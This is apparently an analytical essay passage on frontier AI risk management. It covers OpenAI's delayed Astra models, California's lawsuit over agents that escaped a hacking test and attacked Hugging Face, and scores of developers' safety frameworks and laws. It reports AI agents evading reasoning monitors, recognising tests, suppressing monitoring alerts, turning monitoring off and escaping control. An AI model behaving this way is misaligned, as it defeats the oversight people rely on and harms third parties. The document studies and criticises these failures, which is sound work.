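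The shelving therefore delayed OpenAI's next Astra model by weeks, which seems reasonable if the delay fixed the fault, but it is hard to be sure that it did. The system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Mowshowitz quotes, reports that the model showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested and in some tests was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. A model that recognises a test may behave better during it than in ordinary use, so similar scores are weaker evidence for this model than for the older one.

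OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk*, also published in November, that its stricter requirements were slowing releases. This suggests the September decision was more than a single gesture. But OpenAI sets the bar and can move it, and outsiders can't tell from "didn't quite meet the bar" where it is.

### California's lawsuit

Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 in San Francisco Superior Court. He claims it violated California's Unfair Competition Law and created a public nuisance (conduct that unreasonably interferes with public safety, health or comfort). He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them (Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

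Bonta's main claim is that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He blames a culture that put growth and fast development ahead of safety, echoing Leike's 2024 complaint. He also argues that OpenAI's public safety assurances were deceptive. As evidence that the problem continues, he cites OpenAI's October report that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and turn monitoring off.

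According to the complaint, OpenAI "lost control of its autonomous AI agents over 80 times during testing" (Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). The number is hard to interpret without knowing what counts as losing control. Eighty cases of an agent reading a file it should have left alone would be far less serious than 80 attacks on other companies. Bonta says the full extent is unknown because OpenAI answered his subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages (Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*).

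OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit seemed to "single out OpenAI" for a problem that all the major AI laboratories had identified. He said that since the incident the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions or goals. He added that the company had worked constructively with Bonta's office and would keep doing so.

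The point about other developers has some support. Johnson reports that METR told Congress that many of them rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them. But the reply does little to answer the charge that the attack was foreseeable. If every major laboratory had identified the problem, OpenAI had more reason to expect it when it launched tens of thousands of agents trained to hack.

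OpenAI's better argument is that it was open after the incident. It admitted the hack, brought in outside investigators, and has since disclosed further failures in its monitoring. Bonta has used some of those disclosures against it. Other developers may conclude it is safer to publish less, just as employers in New York had reason to withhold unfavourable bias audits. California could reduce that incentive by requiring every developer to report such incidents. A successful lawsuit would bind only OpenAI. A broader federal bill on AI, which OpenAI and Anthropic both support, was still before Congress when Bonta sued.

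## How developers' safety promises score against risk management practice

Frontier safety frameworks like Anthropic's and OpenAI's score poorly against the risk management of older industries. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of them against practice in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The best got 34%, and the median was 18%. Companies did better on the voluntary commitments they made to the White House from July 2023, averaging 53% in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), but that test was much easier. Both sets of scores depend on what companies publish, and some companies have done more, or less, than they wrote.

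### How the scoring works

Stelling and colleagues worked at SaferAI, a research organisation. The twelve companies they assessed had each published a framework, as promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul. Six others that made the promise, including the French developer Mistral, had not, so the scores leave out companies with even less to assess. The study came out in December 2025, and the scores here are from its 2026 revision.

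The 65 criteria come from an earlier SaferAI paper that adapted established risk management to AI. They cover four areas, each worth a quarter of the total:

- Risk identification means listing known risks, searching for unknown ones and working out how each could lead to harm.
- Risk analysis and evaluation means stating how much risk is acceptable and turning that into thresholds that people can measure.
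- Risk treatment covers security, safeguards against misuse, evidence that a model will not itself cause harm, and monitoring.
- Risk governance covers who decides, who advises, who audits and what the company tells outsiders.

A framework gets 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% on each criterion. It gets 0% if it never mentions the subject, 25% if it gives limited information and 75% if it gives substantial detail with minor gaps. Wording such as "we will" scores higher than "we may consider". Two researchers did the first scoring and two others checked it for consistency. The researchers published their reasons for all 780 scores, since people can reasonably disagree about whether a passage deserves 25% or 50%.

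| Company | Overall | Governance | Treatment | Analysis | Identification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 28% | 13% | 7% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | 23% | 16% | 11% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% |
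| Nvidia | 16% | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% |
| Median | 18% | 20% | 21% | 17% | 16% |
| Peer ceiling | 54% | 75% | 54% | 39% | 47% |

A company that matched the best framework on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median score. Most companies could therefore improve a lot by borrowing from one another.

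### OpenAI's score, step by step

Governance has six parts with different weights. OpenAI's score for it works out as follows.

| Part of governance | Weight | OpenAI's score | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-making | 25% | 28% | 7.0 |
| Advice and challenge | 20% | 48% | 9.6 |
| Audit | 20% | 25% | 5.0 |
| Oversight | 20% | 45% | 9.0 |
| Culture | 10% | 20% | 2.0 |
| Transparency | 5% | 53% | 2.7 |
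| Total | 100% | | 35 |

Each area's score is an average. Under decision-making, OpenAI got 75% for its rules on whether to go ahead with a model, 25% for its procedures after an incident, 10% for naming who owns each risk and 0% for a management risk committee, which averages 28%. Its Safety Advisory Group earned 90%, but that score counts under advice and challenge. OpenAI scored 32%, 28% and 38% in the other three areas, and the average of all four is 33%.

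The order of the top two companies depends on one questionable criterion. Half of the oversight score is for having a body outside the board that supervises decisions. Anthropic gets 75% on this criterion for its Long-Term Benefit Trust and OpenAI gets 0%, although such trusts are not standard practice at airlines or banks. If the oversight score depended only on having a board risk committee, OpenAI would rise to about 36% overall and Anthropic would fall to about 33%. A gap of a few points therefore means little, but no such change would bring Cohere near the top.

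### What the frameworks leave out

Governance has the largest gap between the median company's score, 20%, and what its peers have shown to be possible, 75%. None of the twelve companies has an established central risk function, a unit that coordinates all its work on AI risk. Nvidia comes closest, scoring 50% for teams "tasked with risk management" whose exact roles it doesn't describe. The median score for having a management risk committee is 0%, and only G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, clearly has one.

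Seven of the twelve developers, including OpenAI, Meta and Amazon, scored zero on internal audit. Internal auditors check whether a process works, and they don't report to the people who run it. More internal auditing might have helped Anthropic, which scored 25%. For 11 months it didn't notice that its weapons classifiers were not running on contractors' chats.

All twelve companies also scored zero on letting outside evaluators write their findings without interference, because none of them promised it. METR's reviews show why the promise matters. Anthropic could have vetoed one, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from another.

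Nine of the twelve developers also scored zero on looking for risks that nobody has listed yet, and the other three scored 10% or less. Their frameworks concentrate on familiar categories such as weapons and cyberattacks. This is a serious omission, because Google was unprepared for Gemini's false historical pictures, as OpenAI was for the escape from its hacking test.

### When conduct and documents differ

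Stelling and colleagues scored only the frameworks, not research papers, reports on individual models or other company policies. This is fairer to small companies that publish little, but it can make a company look worse than it is. Microsoft, for example, got 7% for risk identification, although its Responsible AI Standard requires an impact assessment before development starts. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra for faults that its framework's capability thresholds might not have caught.

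Scores can also overstate what a company does in practice. Anthropic had the highest score for risk treatment during some of the months in which its classifiers were partly off. In 2025 xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual summary of test results, after promising in its framework to share such results. The criteria also give credit for having a process, regardless of its quality. A company could score well for setting a capability threshold even if the threshold were too high for any dangerous model to reach.

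Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third, and so has an interest in that result. They also suggest that companies outside the frontier may find it easier to publish ambitious promises because they face less pressure to carry them out.

### Do methods from aviation and nuclear power fit?

In high-risk industries, a company can state its risk tolerance as a probability and a severity, such as less than a 1% chance per year of more than $500 million in damage. No AI developer does this. xAI's framework specifies a severity, more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from misuse, but not how likely such an event would have to be before xAI stopped.

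One defence of the companies is that nobody knows how to calculate the probability of a catastrophe. Airlines can estimate accident rates from records of millions of flights. Nuclear engineers have seen few serious accidents, but they can combine the measured failure rates of parts such as pumps and valves. AI developers have neither a long record of catastrophes nor components with measured failure rates. As a rough rule, *n* trials without a failure show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/*n*. To show from experience alone that the yearly chance of a catastrophe was below one in 1,000, a developer would need about 3,000 years without one.

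Testing can't easily fill the gap. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that reliable testing before release has become harder, because models more often recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them. Several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. In a foreword, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw calls the world's risk management frameworks "still immature", with few quantitative benchmarks, a politician's summary that is nonetheless consistent with the evidence on testing.

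Stelling and colleagues partly accept this defence. They call their criteria aspirational and suggest that the low ceiling of 39% for risk analysis may mean good methods do not exist yet. A score of 18% therefore measures a developer against a demanding ideal, and it would be unfair to treat it as an exam mark.

The defence doesn't explain why no company commits to a number for how well its safeguards must work, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%. Such a commitment is feasible. By the same rule, if 300 attempts all fail, the tester can be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, provided that the attempts resemble those of real attackers. Meeting this threshold wouldn't establish the chance of a catastrophe, but outsiders could check whether the company had met it.

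The defence is weakest for governance. A company doesn't need to know the probability of a disaster to appoint an auditor or a risk committee, and independent challenge is arguably more useful when the numbers are poor, because more depends on judgement. Such bodies don't guarantee safety, since large banks had chief risk officers and risk committees before the 2008 financial crisis. But that experience is a better reason to give an auditor or committee real power than to go without one.

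### Promises to the White House

In July 2023 seven companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, made eight commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised to

1. test their models for dangers, with outside experts
2. share information about risks with governments and one another
3. protect model weights from theft
4. reward outsiders who report flaws
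5. help people recognise AI-generated sound and pictures
6. publish what their models can and cannot do
7. research risks to society, including bias
8. use AI on problems such as climate change and cancer.

Wang and colleagues used the wording of the commitments to write 30 yes-or-no questions. Two researchers searched each company's public statements up to the end of 2024 and answered the questions separately. They agreed on 76% of the 480 answers and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points (83%), and Apple, which had been a signatory for only five months, came last with four (13%).

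The 16 companies scored highest on the commitment about recognising AI-generated content, averaging 92%. But half of them got credit even though they made no models that produce sound or pictures. The other half averaged 84%, still higher than the average for any other commitment.

Companies scored worst on protecting model weights. The paper gives the average as both 17% and 23% because it scores Palantir at zero in the text but gives it full marks in the table of scores. Both figures are low, and a zero may reflect weak security. But companies also have good reason not to describe their defences in detail, and some of the 16 hardly develop their own models, so the promise may never have suited them.

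On other questions, the scoring was generous. All 16 companies got a point for joining a forum on AI safety because they belonged to a consortium run by a US government institute. Meta got a point for working with two charities to protect children, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Wang and colleagues gave such points because the commitments were too vague to support a stricter standard.

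This leniency largely explains how OpenAI could score 83% here and 33% for its framework. Wang and colleagues looked for acceptable evidence that a company had done something, while Stelling and colleagues assessed how fully a company had committed to practices that the nuclear power industry took decades to develop.

Neither study can establish whether the promises changed what companies did. For example, every company reported its models' capabilities, but it would have to do that anyway to sell the models. Giving trust and safety teams enough resources or authority costs more than reporting capabilities and attracts fewer customers, and only Google and Inflection showed that they had done it. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a promise, stating what they did and whether they would have done it anyway.

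### Weaker promises in newer frameworks

Some of the framework scores are already out of date. Anthropic's 34% is for the version of its policy that still contained the pause commitment. xAI and Google DeepMind revised their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were scoring them, and both lost points:

- xAI had promised to notify law enforcement "immediately" in an emergency, but now says that it "may" do so. It also dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards.
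- Google DeepMind had named three internal councils that would review decisions, and now refers to an "appropriate governance function". One of its thresholds used to give a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace of AI progress as an example, but the new wording has no number.

Google DeepMind's framework also now allows the company to consider how much risk a model adds to what competitors' models already pose. Several other frameworks contain similar clauses. If every company measures itself against the others, they can all loosen their safeguards without breaking a promise.

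Newer grades show a similar pattern. For Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, experts graded companies on their conduct and research as well as their policies. Grades for safety frameworks ranged from B- to F, and four of the nine companies failed on governance. Anthropic had the highest overall score, 2.66 on a scale where an A is 4, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026).

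Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that, according to the reviewers, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause. The institute campaigned for a pause in 2023, so it is likely to take such changes seriously. But the grades came out before OpenAI shelved a model in September and Anthropic paused general releases in November, so these two companies' recent conduct has been better than their written promises.

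### Laws that require a framework

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that also covers models they use only internally. This is sensible, given that OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal test. A developer can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is legally unclear. Winshell (2025) writes in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that legislators weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry.

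New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers of these models with annual revenue above $500 million must register with the state and publish a framework. All developers of these models, whatever their revenue, must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, but the reports are exempt from the state's public records law (Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026)). One category of critical safety incident is a loss of control that causes death or injury. The break-in at Hugging Face hurt nobody, so it would not have fallen into that category.

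New York's RAISE Act allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). For any company large enough that it must register, the first fine is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue. The attorney general has set up a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). New York City did less to enforce its law on hiring tools in that law's first years.

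Penalising companies for breaking their own promises makes vague promises legally safer. "We may notify the police" is much harder to violate than "we will notify the police immediately". xAI changed its wording before SB 53 became law, so the law didn't cause that change, but it now gives every large developer a reason to do the same.

The EU's AI Act places duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks, and they can show that they comply by signing a code of practice. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets specified risk management criteria, so a vague document should not be enough. How well this works will depend on how strictly the office assesses the frameworks.

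Supporters of the American approach see it as a first step. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment think tank, argues that regulating too early may lock in bad rules and waiting may leave people exposed. SB 53 lets companies design their own safeguards but makes them disclose evidence that later laws can use. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also calls required transparency the right starting point, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. This is a good argument for the law's first years, when regulators are still learning what a useful framework contains, but it gets weaker if companies respond by writing less in their frameworks.

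California may soon go further. In November 2026 the state published recommendations that it set baseline standards itself, require independent testing throughout a model's development, and have the power to order an emergency shutdown. These are still proposals, but the governor had recently signed two laws that would help carry them out. One sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems, and the other creates a register of AI auditors with standards for their independence (Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026)). Together, the two laws could provide some of the outside checking that most frameworks lack.

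According to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026), a bipartisan discussion draft in Congress, the Great American AI Act, would override state laws on developing AI models for three years. Its sponsors have not formally introduced it.
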